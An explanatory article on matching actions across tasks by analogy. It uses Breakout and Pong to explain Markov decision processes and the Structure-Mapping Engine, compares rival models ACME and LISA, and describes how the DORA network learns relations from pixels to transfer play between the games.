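# Matching actions across tasks by analogy

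## What it means for two actions to correspond

Matching actions across tasks by analogy means finding the action in a new task that plays the same role as a familiar action in an old one. Psychologists treat this as a case of analogy, which Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines as a similarity in which one system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements look alike. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and reward, took up the problem because a program that has mastered one game may fail at another, even when a person would see that the two are nearly the same.

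The standard example uses two early Atari video games. In Breakout, a paddle slides left and right along the bottom of the screen and knocks a ball up into a wall of bricks. In Pong, the paddle slides up and down at one side of the screen, and the player tries to get the ball past an opponent's paddle on the other side. Someone who knows Breakout and plays Pong for the first time will soon treat "up" as the counterpart of "right". It is harder to explain why the two actions correspond, because the movements are at right angles to each other and nothing on the Pong screen shows that one stands in for the other.

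### Three senses of "the same action"

When people call two actions the same, they may mean that the actions share a label, have the same physical effect, or play the same role in reaching the goal. Often all three are true, which is why one phrase is enough in ordinary speech.

Labels are the weakest guide to which actions correspond. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the versions of the Atari games that researchers use, lists controls named RIGHT and LEFT on its pages for both *Breakout* and *Pong*, although the Pong paddle never moves right or left. People originally played both games by turning a wheel, and the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* explains that RIGHT in such games means a turn of the wheel to the right. In Pong that turn moves the paddle up, according to *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024). A program that matched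 actions by name alone would therefore pair rightward movement in Breakout with upward movement in Pong. That pairing happens to be workable, but the program would arrive at it only because of how the wheel was wired.

The match does not extend to the FIRE button. In Breakout the player has to press FIRE to serve the ball at the start and after every lost life. The Pong set-up in the quantum-classical work leaves out FIRE as irrelevant because the ball launches by itself. Actions with different labels can also have the same effect. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that in the Atari game Phoenix the joystick positions DownLeft, Left and UpLeft all produce the same leftward move.

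Physical effect seems a sounder basis for matching actions than their names, but it can still mislead. *Analogy making as amortised model construction* (Nagy, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a child who has only known chairs as things to sit on and then sees one on a pedestal in a museum. The child could climb up and sit, and the seat would hold their weight just as a chair at home does, but this would cause trouble because the same movement has a different role in the museum.

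The main example in that work is the opposite case. A child who knows how keys open doors gets a first email account, and a parent explains that the password is the key to it. Picking up a key and recalling a password, which is a mental act, have no movement in common. Yet each supplies what a person needs to get past a barrier, and neither a wrong key of similar shape nor a wrong password of similar length will work. The analogy is incomplete, since nothing about a password corresponds to turning a key, but the child can still learn a lot from it, for instance that a stolen password lets the thief in and that sharing it gives a friend access.

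The Breakout player relies on this shared function. Moving right and moving up both bring the paddle towards the ball's path. An action's label and physical effect are at best clues to its function.

### A task written out in full

Comparing tasks precisely requires a way to write them down. Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), and the example of the door and its key illustrates all the parts of one.

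A *state* is a situation the agent can be in. The door task has three: door locked and no key, door locked and key in hand, and door open. The agent always starts in the first. An *action* is something the agent can do, here fetching the key, turning the key or pushing the door. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. Suppose that fetching the key always works and pushing a locked door does nothing. The lock is stiff, so turning the key opens the door eight times in ten and otherwise changes nothing. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, 1 when the door opens and 0 otherwise.

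A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state. The sensible policy here is to fetch the key if it isn't in hand, and otherwise to turn it until the lock opens. A policy's *value* is the average total reward it earns, with each reward multiplied by a constant factor for every step of delay. If the factor is 0.9, the value v of the sensible policy with the key in hand satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × v, so v is about 0.98. At the start, one step earlier, the value is 0.9 times that, or about 0.88. Pushing at the locked door forever has a value of zero.

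Getting into an email account has the same structure as getting through a locked door. Nagy and colleagues pair the locked door with the logged-out account, and getting the key with recalling the password. The remaining rows below list the other pairs for the small version of the task.

| | Door | Email account |
|---|---|---|
| State | locked, no key | logged out, password not in mind |
| State | locked, key in hand | logged out, password in mind |
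| State | open | logged in |
| Action | fetch the key | recall the password |
| Action | turn the key | type the password and click "login" |
| Action | push the locked door | click "login" with the field empty |

The door is the *source task*, which the agent has already learned, and the account is the *target task*, where it applies that knowledge. (Psychologists often write "base" for source.) Each row is a *correspondence*, a pairing of one element of the source with one of the target, and the table as a whole is a *mapping*. The match is imperfect. A login page is not stiff, and the right password works every time, so the transition probabilities differ and so does the value of the sensible policy. The policy itself, which is to get the thing you lack and then use it, transfers unchanged. A formal definition is needed to set how closely probabilities and rewards must agree before two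 tasks count as equivalent.

Some definitions of analogous tasks leave actions out of the mapping. *ASPECT* (2026) calls a target task analogous to a source task if the target's objects can be replaced with source objects so that every action keeps its reward and transition probabilities. Each action is matched with itself, which suits an agent whose controls stay the same while the things around it change. It doesn't suit the Pong player, who has to find out which controls correspond.

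### Relations and roles

An MDP's states can be bare labels, such as 1, 2 and 3, with no internal structure, but matching tasks by analogy requires knowing what each state contains. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), which gave most later work on analogy its framework, separates attributes from relations. An attribute describes one thing, as in large(ball). A *relation* links two or more things, as in left-of(paddle, ball) or enables(fetch key, turn key).

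A *role* is the place a thing fills in a relation. In left-of(paddle, ball), the paddle fills the role of the thing on the left and the ball fills the role of the thing on the right. Swapping them keeps the same relation but reverses the situation, and with it the correct move. Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022) emphasize in *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization* that a player who knows only that something is to the left of something else has no basis for deciding which way to move.

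Matching things by role can give different pairs than matching them by appearance. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) describes two rows of three circles, with the circles in each row getting smaller from left to right. The smallest circle in one row is the same size as the middle circle in the other. Someone matching by size would pair those two, but people who compare the rows as wholes pair the smallest circles with each other, because each is the last in a shrinking series.

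The same thing happens inside a single computer system with a single set of commands. *Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a database in which an action on a shipment also changes the payment linked to it. Suppose a program records every edit the action makes and replays those edits for another shipment. The replay fails because the second shipment and its payment are in different rows. Even with the right rows, the list would be missing an edit, because this payment starts from a different value and another field has to change. The knowledge that carries over identifies the rows by their roles, as the shipment the action targets and the payment linked to it.

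*Analogical mapping*, then, is finding a mapping by matching relations and roles instead of appearances.

### The inference in four steps

The Breakout player's reasoning has four steps: describe both tasks, find a mapping between the descriptions, project what is known of the source onto the target, and test the result. The player must have thought of Breakout before taking these steps. Gentner treats retrieval, the recall of a suitable source from memory, as a separate stage, and people are poor at it when the two cases do not look alike.

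The description has to use terms that apply to both games. For Breakout, part of it might be that the paddle is to the left of the ball and moving right closes the gap. For Pong, it might be that the paddle is below the ball and moving up closes the gap.

In a mapping between Breakout and Pong, paddle corresponds to paddle, ball to ball, left-of to below, and "right" to "up", since each of these moves brings the paddle closer to the ball in its own game. The pairing of the actions depends on the pairing of the relations. Doumas and colleagues illustrate the idea by mapping left-of onto above, and under that mapping "right" corresponds to "down". This works just as well if the player uses it consistently. So "up" is the counterpart of "right" only as part of a whole mapping, and a player who combined the action pairing from one mapping with the relation pairing from the other would move away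 from the ball. Some objects have no counterpart. *Visual Analogies between Atari Games for Studying Transfer Learning in RL* (2018) notes that this is true of the opponent in Pong, which matches nothing in Breakout.

Projection turns a rule for the source task into a rule for the target by replacing each term with its counterpart. In Breakout, if the paddle is left of the ball, the player should move right. Replacing "left of" with "below" and "right" with "up" gives a rule for Pong, that if the paddle is below the ball, the player should move up. The new rule is a *candidate inference*, meaning that the player has carried it over from the source without yet seeing it hold in the target. *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning* (2018) reported a computer model that did this with Breakout and Pong, pairing the sideways moves of one paddle with the up-and-down moves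 of the other.

The last step matters because an analogy can be wrong. Gentner lists three things a reasoner can check by thought alone: whether the mapping is consistent with itself, whether its inferences contradict anything known about the target, and, where there is a goal, whether they bear on it. A player can also test the mapping by acting. One press of the button shows whether the paddle goes up, but finding out whether following the ball raises the score takes longer because the games score differently. In Breakout, the player earns points for hitting bricks and loses one of five lives for a miss. In Pong, the player gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses one when it gets past the player. The rule "do not let the ball through" therefore still applies in Pong, but "hit the bricks" does not, because Pong has no bricks.

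A candidate inference can also be right about direction but wrong about timing. *Visual Analogies between Atari Games* found this problem between Pong and the Atari game Tennis, because the tennis player is slower relative to the ball than the Pong paddle is. Someone who brought Pong habits to Tennis would move in the right direction but might arrive late.

### Why a list of pictures and buttons gives nothing to map

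Suppose the player had instead learned Breakout as an enormous list of entries of the form "in this picture, press this button". (Each entry would need several pictures in a row, since a single image shows where the ball is but not where it is going. Castro describes the usual practice of giving programs a stack of four.) With a complete enough list, the player could be excellent at Breakout. The list would be useless from the first screen of Pong, because none of its pictures appear in that game.

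To pair a Breakout screen with a Pong screen, the player needs a reason to choose that Pong screen over the others. The natural reason is that in both screens the paddle has fallen short of the ball on the side where the ball is heading. But the list contains only whole screens, without identifying the paddle, the ball or their relative positions, and a whole Breakout screen is simply different from a whole Pong screen.

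The problem arises even within a single game. Doumas and colleagues imagine a network with one unit for "paddle at position 10, ball at position 11" and another for "paddle at 12, ball at 15". What the network learns about the first case doesn't transfer to the second, though a person would call both "paddle left of ball" and move right. A representation of left-of that applies wherever the objects are would work even on a wider screen, and it gives an analogy a relation to match across games.

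The button half of each entry is incomplete too, because it records what the player pressed but not what the press did. An agent that also recorded which picture followed each press would have the game's transitions. It could then compare two games by how actions lead from one state to another, without naming any relations. Work on equivalent decision problems takes this approach.

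## Aligning two tasks by their shared relations

After an agent has described two tasks as objects and the relations between them, it must still choose among many possible mappings from one task to the other. Gentner's structure-mapping theory is an account of how people make that choice. The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) is a program that implements the theory step by step, so one can see why it pairs one action with another.

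### The rules of structure-mapping

Someone who knows the solar system and hears for the first time that an atom is like it will conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. Gentner's explanation is that people interpret an analogy by dropping the attributes of the objects and trying to keep the relations between them. So "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

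These two rules alone would carry over too many relations. The sun is more massive than a planet and also hotter, but only the difference in mass has a counterpart in the atom. Gentner explains that mass belongs to a connected system with the attraction and the orbits. If the planet were the heavier body, the sun would revolve around it, whereas a change in temperature would not affect the orbits. People therefore favour relations that belong to such a system, a preference Gentner calls *systematicity*. *Higher-order* relations connect the system by linking whole statements, as in cause[attracts(sun, planet), revolves-around(planet, sun)].

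A footnote in the 1983 theory states that each thing has only one counterpart, with exceptions. In *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989) made this a strict requirement, so that no element of the source may pair with two elements of the target, or the reverse. They also required that when two relations match, the things in the same positions match too. If "take key enables unlock door" matches "fetch plank enables lay plank", then taking the key has to pair with fetching the plank, and unlocking the door with laying the plank. Both requirements support inference, because a rule about the key can become a rule about the plank only if the key has a single counterpart.

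Relations also have to be identical to match. Gentner argues that if similar relations could match, one would have to explain their similarity by comparing their parts, then the parts of those parts, and so on without end. SME makes an exception for functions, which name quantities, so water pressure can match temperature when the "greater than" statements that contain them match.

### Three actions and six pairings

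Suppose an agent has learned to leave a locked room by taking a key, unlocking the door and walking through. Its new task is to cross a stream by fetching a plank, laying it over the water and walking across. In each task, the first action enables the second and the second enables the third, which makes two "enables" links per task. The three actions in one task can be paired one-to-one with the three in the other in six ways.

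| Take key | Unlock door | Walk through | Links preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| fetch plank | lay plank | walk across | 2 |
| lay plank | walk across | fetch plank | 1 |
| walk across | fetch plank | lay plank | 1 |
| fetch plank | walk across | lay plank | 0 |
| lay plank | fetch plank | walk across | 0 |
| walk across | lay plank | fetch plank | 0 |

Only the pairing in the top row keeps both links. An agent can check six pairings one by one, but ten actions have more than 3.5 million, so SME works upwards from the relations instead of listing the pairings.

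SME first finds local matches by comparing every statement in the source with every statement in the target and keeping the pairs that use the same relation. Two links in each task give four such matches, and each match tentatively pairs the actions in its two statements. Matching "take key enables unlock door" with "lay plank enables walk across", for instance, pairs taking the key with laying the plank and unlocking the door with walking across. SME doesn't yet check whether these pairings are consistent with one another. No match pairs "take key" with "walk across", because "take key" appears only as an enabling action and "walk across" only as an enabled one.

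The program then works out which matches are compatible. Two matches conflict if they would give one action two counterparts. In this example, only two matches are compatible: the one between take–unlock and fetch–lay, and the one between unlock–walk and lay–walk. Both pair unlocking the door with laying the plank. SME merges compatible matches until it can add no more, which produces three mappings here. These are the three rows of the table that preserve at least one link, and the program never builds the other three.

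SME ranks the mappings by adding up the evidence scores of their local matches. Two of its rules illustrate the method. A match between identical relations earns 0.5, and every match passes 80% of its evidence down to the pairs beneath it. If a pair receives evidence a and b from two matches, its total is a + b − ab, which never exceeds 1. In the top-row mapping, each link earns 0.5. The pairs take–fetch and walk–walk receive 0.4 each, and unlock–lay receives 0.4 from each link, for a total of 0.64. The mapping's score is therefore 2.44. The two mappings that preserve one link score 1.3 each.

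Falkenhainer and colleagues ran the full set of rules on the atom and the solar system. The standard reading scored 6.03. A mapping that paired the same objects but matched the sun's temperature to the mass of the nucleus scored 4.04, mainly because temperature, in the description of the solar system, isn't part of any connected system that could carry over to the atom. A third mapping, which matched the mass of the sun to the mass of the electron, scored 1.87.

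### A look-alike action

Suppose there is a key on the bank of the stream that belongs to a boathouse and doesn't help the agent cross. Picking it up still looks just like the action the agent performed in the room. Psychologists call this a *cross-mapping*, a case in which appearance suggests one pairing and structure suggests another.

Under SME's 1989 rules for analogy, the key on the bank has no effect on the match. The program pairs two actions only when a matched relation contains them, and picking up this key enables nothing. But that version made the user choose between separate rules for analogy, overall similarity and mere appearance. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*, dropped the separate rules, arguing that people don't know in advance what kind of match they will find. The current program matches attributes as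 well as relations, so the look-alike key can compete for a match.

Under the 1989 scoring rules, shared attributes can outweigh shared relations. If both descriptions record the attribute "involves a key" for the two key-taking actions, that match earns 0.5 and passes 0.4 to the pair of actions, the same amounts that the take–unlock link and the take–fetch pair had contributed. A mapping that pairs "take key" with the look-alike and leaves the other two actions as before then ties at 2.44. With a second shared attribute, such as "ends with metal in hand", it scores 3.18 and wins.

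Systematicity can reverse this. Suppose that both descriptions also contain a higher-order statement that one link serves the other: the agent takes the key to unlock the door, and unlocks the door to walk through. The match between these statements scores 0.5 and raises the score of each link beneath it from 0.5 to 0.7, which in turn raises the scores of the actions. The correct mapping now totals 3.83. The look-alike doesn't get this increase, because SME treats everything under a matched higher-order statement as one block and the look-alike conflicts with part of it. The best mapping that includes the look-alike scores 2.94.

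Falkenhainer and colleagues tested the analogy rules on longer material of this kind. In one story, a hawk offers feathers to a hunter who has shot at her and missed, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. SME gave this story a higher match score with one about a small country that sells computers to a hostile neighbour (22.4) than with one about an eagle who gives feathers to a sportsman and dies anyway (16.8). Across five sets of such stories, the program's scores agreed well with people's judgements of which comparisons were sound.

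### Projecting a rule through the mapping

The agent may know more about the room than the three actions. For example, it may have learned that a guard sometimes takes the key, and that the agent must then fetch it again before going to the door. SME carries over to the target the source statements that connect to the mapping but have no match there. If both descriptions record what each action uses, the plank corresponds to the key, even if a real key is lying on the bank.

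The guard has no counterpart in the stream task, so SME fills the gap with a placeholder that stands for "something like the guard". The candidate inference is that if something like the guard takes the plank away, the agent should fetch it again before going back to the stream. The current could well play this role by carrying off the plank.

Falkenhainer and colleagues describe a case in PHINEAS, a learning program that used SME to explain heat flow by analogy with water flow. The water flowed between vessels through a pipe, but nothing in the description of a hot horseshoe in cold water matched the pipe. The program carried over a placeholder, "something like a pipe", then searched its general knowledge of paths and found immersion and physical contact as possible substitutes. Such placeholders can also mislead. Physicists once supposed that light needed an ether to travel through because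 other waves need a medium.

SME checks its inferences only for direct reversals of statements already known in the target. For example, it discards "the planet is more massive than the sun" if the target already contains the opposite statement. Other programs must do any further checking, or an agent can test an inference directly, for example by seeing whether the plank stays in place.

### Two rival models: ACME and LISA

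SME's mapping stage has no information about the agent's goal. Holyoak and Thagard's 1989 program, ACME, does use the goal. In their later overview, *Analog mind*, they name three kinds of constraint that jointly guide analogy: similarity, structure and purpose. Burns and Holyoak describe ACME as a network with one unit for each possible pairing, which reaches a mapping by settling under all the constraints at once, with structure having the most influence. Units for pairings that fit together raise each other's activity, and units for rival pairings lower it. In the stream task, take–fetch and unlock–lay would support each other. The look-alike would get some activity from its resemblance to the original, and the agent's goal would add activity to the pairings relevant to it.

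The two models therefore differ on what a change of purpose should do. If the agent wants the boathouse and not the far bank, ACME's mapping can shift towards the look-alike key even when both descriptions stay the same. In the 1989 version of SME, identical descriptions give identical mappings, and the goal affects only what is compared before mapping and what is used afterwards. Falkenhainer and colleagues defended this separation by pointing out that people often notice things through an analogy that are unrelated to their purpose at the time. A year later, in *Making SME greedy and pragmatic*, Forbus and Oblinger called the lack of any mechanism for focusing on the analogizer's goals a significant drawback and added one, which narrowed the disagreement.

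SME and ACME also differ on one-to-one pairing, which is a fixed rule in SME but a constraint that strong evidence can override in ACME. A known test case compares the two American baseball leagues when the pitcher batted in one and a designated hitter batted for the pitcher in the other. The pitcher who bats seems to correspond to both the pitcher and the designated hitter in the other league. ACME could keep both pairings, while SME would produce two separate mappings, one for defence and one for offence.

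*Distributed Representations of Structure* (Hummel and Holyoak, 1997) presents LISA, a model that starts from the limits of memory. LISA represents actions, objects and roles as patterns of activity spread over many units. In a shorter overview, Hummel and Holyoak explain that these patterns join into statements by firing in synchrony. For example, the units for "take key" fire together with those for the enabling role, and out of step with the units for "unlock door", which fire with those for the enabled role. Only a few groups can stay out of step with one another at once, so LISA has to map a large description in pieces.

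This makes the order and grouping of the statements matter. Alone, "take key enables unlock door" fits "fetch plank enables lay plank" and "lay plank enables walk across" equally well, and only both links together settle the mapping. If LISA is right, people should make more errors when they receive the statements that jointly determine a mapping separately, or when something else occupies their memory. Order makes no difference in SME, because the program compares all the statements before it builds a mapping. In LISA, related but different relations can also partly match because their patterns can overlap, while the original SME requires identical relations.

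Forbus and colleagues found that descriptions in their working models of reasoning typically held between 10 and 100 relations, with an average of 87 in a set of physics problems. That is awkward for a model of human thinking if short-term memory holds about four items. They answer that experts, and ordinary readers of meaningful text, can keep much more available than the usual estimates allow, and that a connected system of relations may count as a single item. SME also predicts a result that they know of no other model predicting. People are faster to say that two things are different when the two are very unlike, but faster to name a difference when they are very similar. SME detects a poor match in its first step, but it finds a specific difference only after completing the alignment, which it does sooner for similar things.

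### Why the best mapping is hard to find

SME's early steps take little computation, but in the last merge the number of combinations grows, in the worst case, as the factorial of the number of statements. Falkenhainer and colleagues ran into this case with flat descriptions that repeat one relation many times. One PHINEAS problem took 53 minutes, then 34 seconds after they added more higher-order structure to the description.

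Finding the best mapping is NP-complete in general, as Wareham notes in the lecture slides *How We Think*. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can find the best mapping in every case in time polynomial in the size of the descriptions. The problem is hard even when the only relation in each task is "linked to". The descriptions are then two networks of points and lines, and finding the mapping that preserves the most links means finding the largest pattern the networks share, which is a standard hard problem.

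Restricting the descriptions can make the problem tractable, but Wareham reports that *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models* (van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, 2008) examined every published conjecture about which restrictions do so and found them all wrong. Limiting the number of objects does work. If relations match only when identical, then choosing a counterpart for each object settles which relations match, and checking them is quick. With five objects on each side there are only 120 complete pairings to try, however many relations connect the objects. A small game may well have few enough objects, but a long textbook problem, where Forbus and colleagues counted as many as 71 entities, does not.

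The current SME builds a mapping with a *greedy* merge, which starts with the highest-scoring cluster of matches and keeps adding the next best consistent cluster until nothing more fits. Forbus and Oblinger introduced the method because building every interpretation was slow and implausible as a model of human thinking. The running time now grows at most as n² log n, where n is the number of items in a description. However, the greedy merge sometimes misses the best mapping. Suppose one cluster scores 5 and conflicts with two others, which score 4 each and are consistent with each other. The greedy merge takes the 5 and stops, although the other two together would score 8. As a partial safeguard, the program can return up to three mappings, provided that each scores within 20% of the best one found.

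Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, object to using shortcuts of this kind to defend a psychological theory. If the theory is that people compute the best mapping, a procedure that sometimes computes a different one does not explain how they do it. They recommend revising the theory, for example by claiming only that people find the best mapping for descriptions of some restricted kind. The objection matters when using SME's speed as evidence about the mind, but an engineer can ignore it, since a game-playing agent needs only a good mapping that arrives in time.

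### Who writes the descriptions?

The stream example worked because both descriptions contained the word "enables". If one had used "makes possible" instead, the program would have found no links to match. Similarly, whether the look-alike key was the best match depended on whether someone had written down two attributes or a higher-order statement. Whoever chose those statements therefore did much to determine which match the program found.

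In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that SME's results depend heavily on how a programmer encodes each situation, and that the published examples came with encodings that had just the right shape. They made the same objection to a whole tradition of AI programs. They predicted that relying on inflexible descriptions written by a programmer would eventually "prove to be a dead end", a passage quoted in *Analogy Just Looks Like* (1998), a reply from the structure-mapping side. They also rejected the idea that a separate module could supply finished descriptions for SME to match. In their view, perceiving a situation and finding an analogy for it shape each other, because which features of one thing are relevant depends on what it is being compared with.

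Falkenhainer and colleagues recognized part of the danger and used the same rules and standard vocabulary in all their experiments. They also showed that the program's results depend heavily on that vocabulary. When they let any relation match any other in the comparison of water flow and heat flow, the number of local matches rose about fivefold, to 74, and the program inferred that the coffee's being liquid was greater than the diameter of the ice cube.

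Forbus and colleagues concede that hand-made descriptions let a modeller steer the result, often unknowingly, and point out that prominent rival models, including ACME and LISA, had been tested only on such descriptions. Their best evidence comes from descriptions that SME's builders did not write. In one study, a drawing program automatically turned pictures into spatial relations, and a model built on SME picked the odd one out in 39 of 45 visual puzzles. Most of the six it missed were also among the hardest for people. In another study, the Educational Testing Service, an American exam company, wrote physics problems and worked solutions without knowing how the program being tested reasoned, and that program transferred what it learned to six kinds of altered problem.

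These studies largely answer the charge that programmers tailor each example, but they don't show where the vocabulary comes from. The exam company encoded old and new problems in one shared set of terms, and the drawing program had relations such as "above" built in. Later versions of SME can match two different relations if a larger structure suggests the match and both fall under a close common category, but somebody has to supply the categories. *A Change for the Better?* proves that even a basic form of rewriting one description to fit the other's terms is computationally intractable. A program that sees only the pixels of Breakout and Pong has to learn its relations before it can align the two games.

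## Learning the roles from the screen: from Breakout to Pong

An Atari game gives a program a grid of coloured pixels, with no labels for the paddle or the ball, or for which is to the left of the other. Doumas and colleagues built a neural network called DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy), an extension of LISA, that learns such relations from pictures and uses them to carry its way of playing from Breakout to Pong. They propose it as a theory of how people apply what they know to tasks that look quite different. Because DORA works through every step from picture to move, one can trace where its pairing of "right" with "up" comes from.

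### From positions to "more" and "less"

A separate program finds the edges in each picture, treats every closed outline as one object, and gives DORA the object's position, size and colour. The farther an object is from the edge of the screen, the more units in the network become active to represent its position. This input describes each object by itself and contains no relations between objects.

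Relations come from comparing two amounts. If the units for the ball's horizontal position have activities a₁, a₂ and so on, and those for the paddle have activities b₁, b₂ and so on, the comparison comes to

E = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Suppose the ball is at position 15 and the paddle at 10, with one active unit per step. Then E is 5. If the ball is at 120 and the paddle at 90, E is 30. E varies in size from screen to screen, but it is positive in every case where the ball is to the right of the paddle, negative when the ball is to the left, and zero when the two are level.

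A small circuit turns this sign into an order of firing. The unit for the ball and the unit for the paddle inhibit each other, so the one with the larger input fires first. After a short time, an inhibitor attached to that unit silences it, and the other unit fires. In a further group, some units respond to whichever object fires first, some to the one that fires second, and some to two objects firing together, which happens when the amounts are equal. These units start with random connections to a pool of spare feature units, and learning strengthens the connections until each kind of timing has a different set of features. The three sets then serve as DORA's "more", "less" and "same".

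Since the circuit responds only to which input is larger, what it learns from size also works for height or horizontal position. It would also apply "more" and "less" to properties that don't come in amounts. Doumas and colleagues concede that something must limit when the circuit runs, but they leave most of that question open.

At this point the network has marked one particular ball as "more, and at position 15". DORA separates the role from the object by comparing examples, such as a ball and a paddle from different screens, each higher than something else on its own screen. Both objects activate their features at once, and the features they share receive about twice as much input as the rest. A newly recruited unit strengthens its connections to the most active features, so it mainly represents the overlap, "more" and "height". Further comparisons weaken any remaining traces of particular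 positions. The resulting unit represents being higher than something and can apply to any object.

The relation "above" needs two roles, which occur together because whenever one object is higher, another is lower. DORA compares two such pairs, for example a ball over a paddle and a paddle over a ball. The units for the higher and lower objects alternate in step across the two examples, and a new unit farther up the network learns to connect them. This unit represents the whole relation above(x, y).

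DORA learns the roles without rewards or corrections. In a first test, it received 150 pictures, each with two to five shapes. On each learning trial it took one picture, retrieved something similar from memory and compared the two. For roughly the first 300 trials it learned mostly single roles. By the 1,000th trial it had learned all fifteen relations the pictures allowed, including above, wider and same-size. When the researchers described each object on fifty dimensions instead of five, learning took about 10,000 trials, so the number of trials grew in proportion to how much there was to learn.

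### Keeping track of which object is above

If the units for "higher", "lower", "ball" and "paddle" are all active, the network still has to record which object is the higher one. DORA does this by the order of firing. For above(ball, paddle), the units fire in the order higher, ball, lower, paddle. For above(paddle, ball), the same units fire in the order higher, paddle, lower, ball. (In LISA, a role and its object fire together instead.)

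This temporary link between a role and the object that fills it is called *binding*. DORA can make and undo the link without changing what the role unit or the object unit stands for, because a unit's activity represents its meaning, while the timing of that activity represents the link. A network with a single unit for "ball above paddle" would have to learn a new unit for every other pair of objects.

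Doumas and colleagues' main theoretical claim is that broad transfer between tasks requires representations that keep roles and objects separate and bind them explicitly. They allow the binding signal to be timing or any other signal that is independent of the units it binds.

### How "up" comes to match "right"

Button labels contain nothing DORA can compare, so the model describes each action by its effect on the paddle. It represents moving right as right-of(paddle after, paddle before) and moving up as above(paddle after, paddle before). DORA therefore describes actions with the same relations it uses to describe the game.

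DORA uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to learn which action suits each situation. It keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action, and each cell holds an estimate of the total reward to come. After every move, the estimate shifts a fraction of the way, set by the learning rate, towards the reward just received plus 0.99 times the best estimate for the new state. Suppose a cell holds 0.5, the move earns no reward, the best cell for the next state holds 0.8, and the learning rate is 0.1. The target is 0.792, so the cell rises to about 0.53. A state in Breakout consists of where the ball is relative to the paddle and which way the ball has moved since the previous screen. Each can be left, right or the same, so there are only nine states.

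DORA obtains the Breakout rules (left) from this table and infers the Pong rules (right) by analogy. The table leaves out the ball's movement. "Same-x" means an equal horizontal position, and "same-y" means an equal vertical position.

| Breakout: if | then move | Pong: if | then move |
|---|---|---|---|
| right-of(ball, paddle) | right | above(ball, paddle) | up |
| left-of(ball, paddle) | left | below(ball, paddle) | down |
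| same-x(ball, paddle) | not at all | same-y(ball, paddle) | not at all |

The 2022 article swaps the ball and the paddle in one statement of the leftward rule, which would send the paddle away from the ball. An earlier preprint, *Relation learning in a neurocomputational architecture supports cross-domain transfer* (Doumas, Puebla and colleagues, 2019), has them in the correct order and works through the inference step by step.

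During its first game of Pong, DORA samples the available moves, describes each one as a relation between the paddle before and after, and retrieves the Breakout rules from memory. It then has to match "above" with "right-of". Unlike the original SME, DORA can pair two different relations, because its roles consist of features, and "more in height" and "more in horizontal position" both include "more". In each game, the paddle after the move fills the "more" role and the paddle before the move fills the "less" role. So "up" corresponds to "right", and "down" to "left". (If DORA measured height from the top of the screen, "up" would pair with "left", which would work just as well.)

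So far the Pong side contains only the action, above(paddle after, paddle before). The condition for taking it has to come from Breakout. As DORA runs through the Breakout rule, units activate their counterparts on the Pong side: "more in horizontal position" activates "more in height", and the Breakout paddle activates the Pong paddle. The ball has no counterpart yet, so its unit inhibits everything on the Pong side. This inhibition triggers the recruitment of a new unit, which takes on the ball's features and becomes linked to "more in height". DORA builds the missing relation in the same way, producing above(ball, paddle before). The complete rule is that if the ball is above the paddle, the paddle should move up.

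SME similarly fills gaps in the target with placeholders. Here, though, DORA starts the inference by pairing the moves, and that pairing determines which relation between ball and paddle replaces the one in Breakout.

### What the simulations found

Doumas and colleagues first had DORA play 250 games of Breakout with random moves to collect screens. To make learning harder, they gave every object 100 irrelevant features drawn at random from 10,000. DORA learned its relations from these screens in 2,500 trials and then played 1,000 games with Q-learning. After that it played 100 games of Pong with no further training.

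They ran the same test on four other networks. Two were deep Q-networks, which estimate the values of actions with a neural network instead of a table. One received the pixels and the other received the objects that DORA's visual program had picked out. A third network learned from examples of the correct move, and the fourth was a graph network, which represents objects as points and pairs of objects as links between them. Both also received the objects from DORA's visual program. All the networks learned to play Breakout well.

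| System | Input | Games of Breakout | Pong without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | objects | 250 random, then 1,000 | good from the first game |
| Deep Q-network | pixels | 31,003 | no transfer |
| Deep Q-network | objects | 20,739 | no transfer |
| Network shown correct moves | objects | 4,002 | no transfer |
| Graph network | objects | 10,000 | no transfer |

The article shows the Pong scores in charts and describes DORA's first game as that of "a good rookie rather than a rank novice". DORA kept up this level over the 100 games, while the charts show zero for the other networks. This presumably means that they won no points, although *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning*, the first version of the work, subtracted the opponent's points from the player's own, so zero there would be a draw. DORA did equally well when it went from Pong to Breakout.

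The researchers then tested whether the relations had to come from a game. They had DORA learn relations from 300 pictures in CLEVR, a collection of images of simple three-dimensional objects. With these relations, DORA needed 800 games to learn Breakout instead of 1,250 and again transferred to Pong. Unlike the main result, this shows that DORA does not depend on relations shaped by Breakout's own screens.

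Doumas and colleagues also tested whether learning Pong damaged performance on Breakout. After the other networks were trained to play Pong competently, all of them did very badly at Breakout. DORA's Breakout scores did not drop significantly, but DORA had not been learning while it played Pong, so nothing new could have overwritten its old knowledge. Doumas and colleagues point out that networks can avoid such forgetting by practising both games in alternation, but that people usually have to learn one thing after another.

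For a human comparison, the researchers had people play one game for 50 minutes and then the other for 10, and found transfer in both directions. The study was small, and the researchers acknowledge that people bring a wide range of other knowledge to a video game. The results show that people transfer between these two games, but can't show that they do so the way DORA does.

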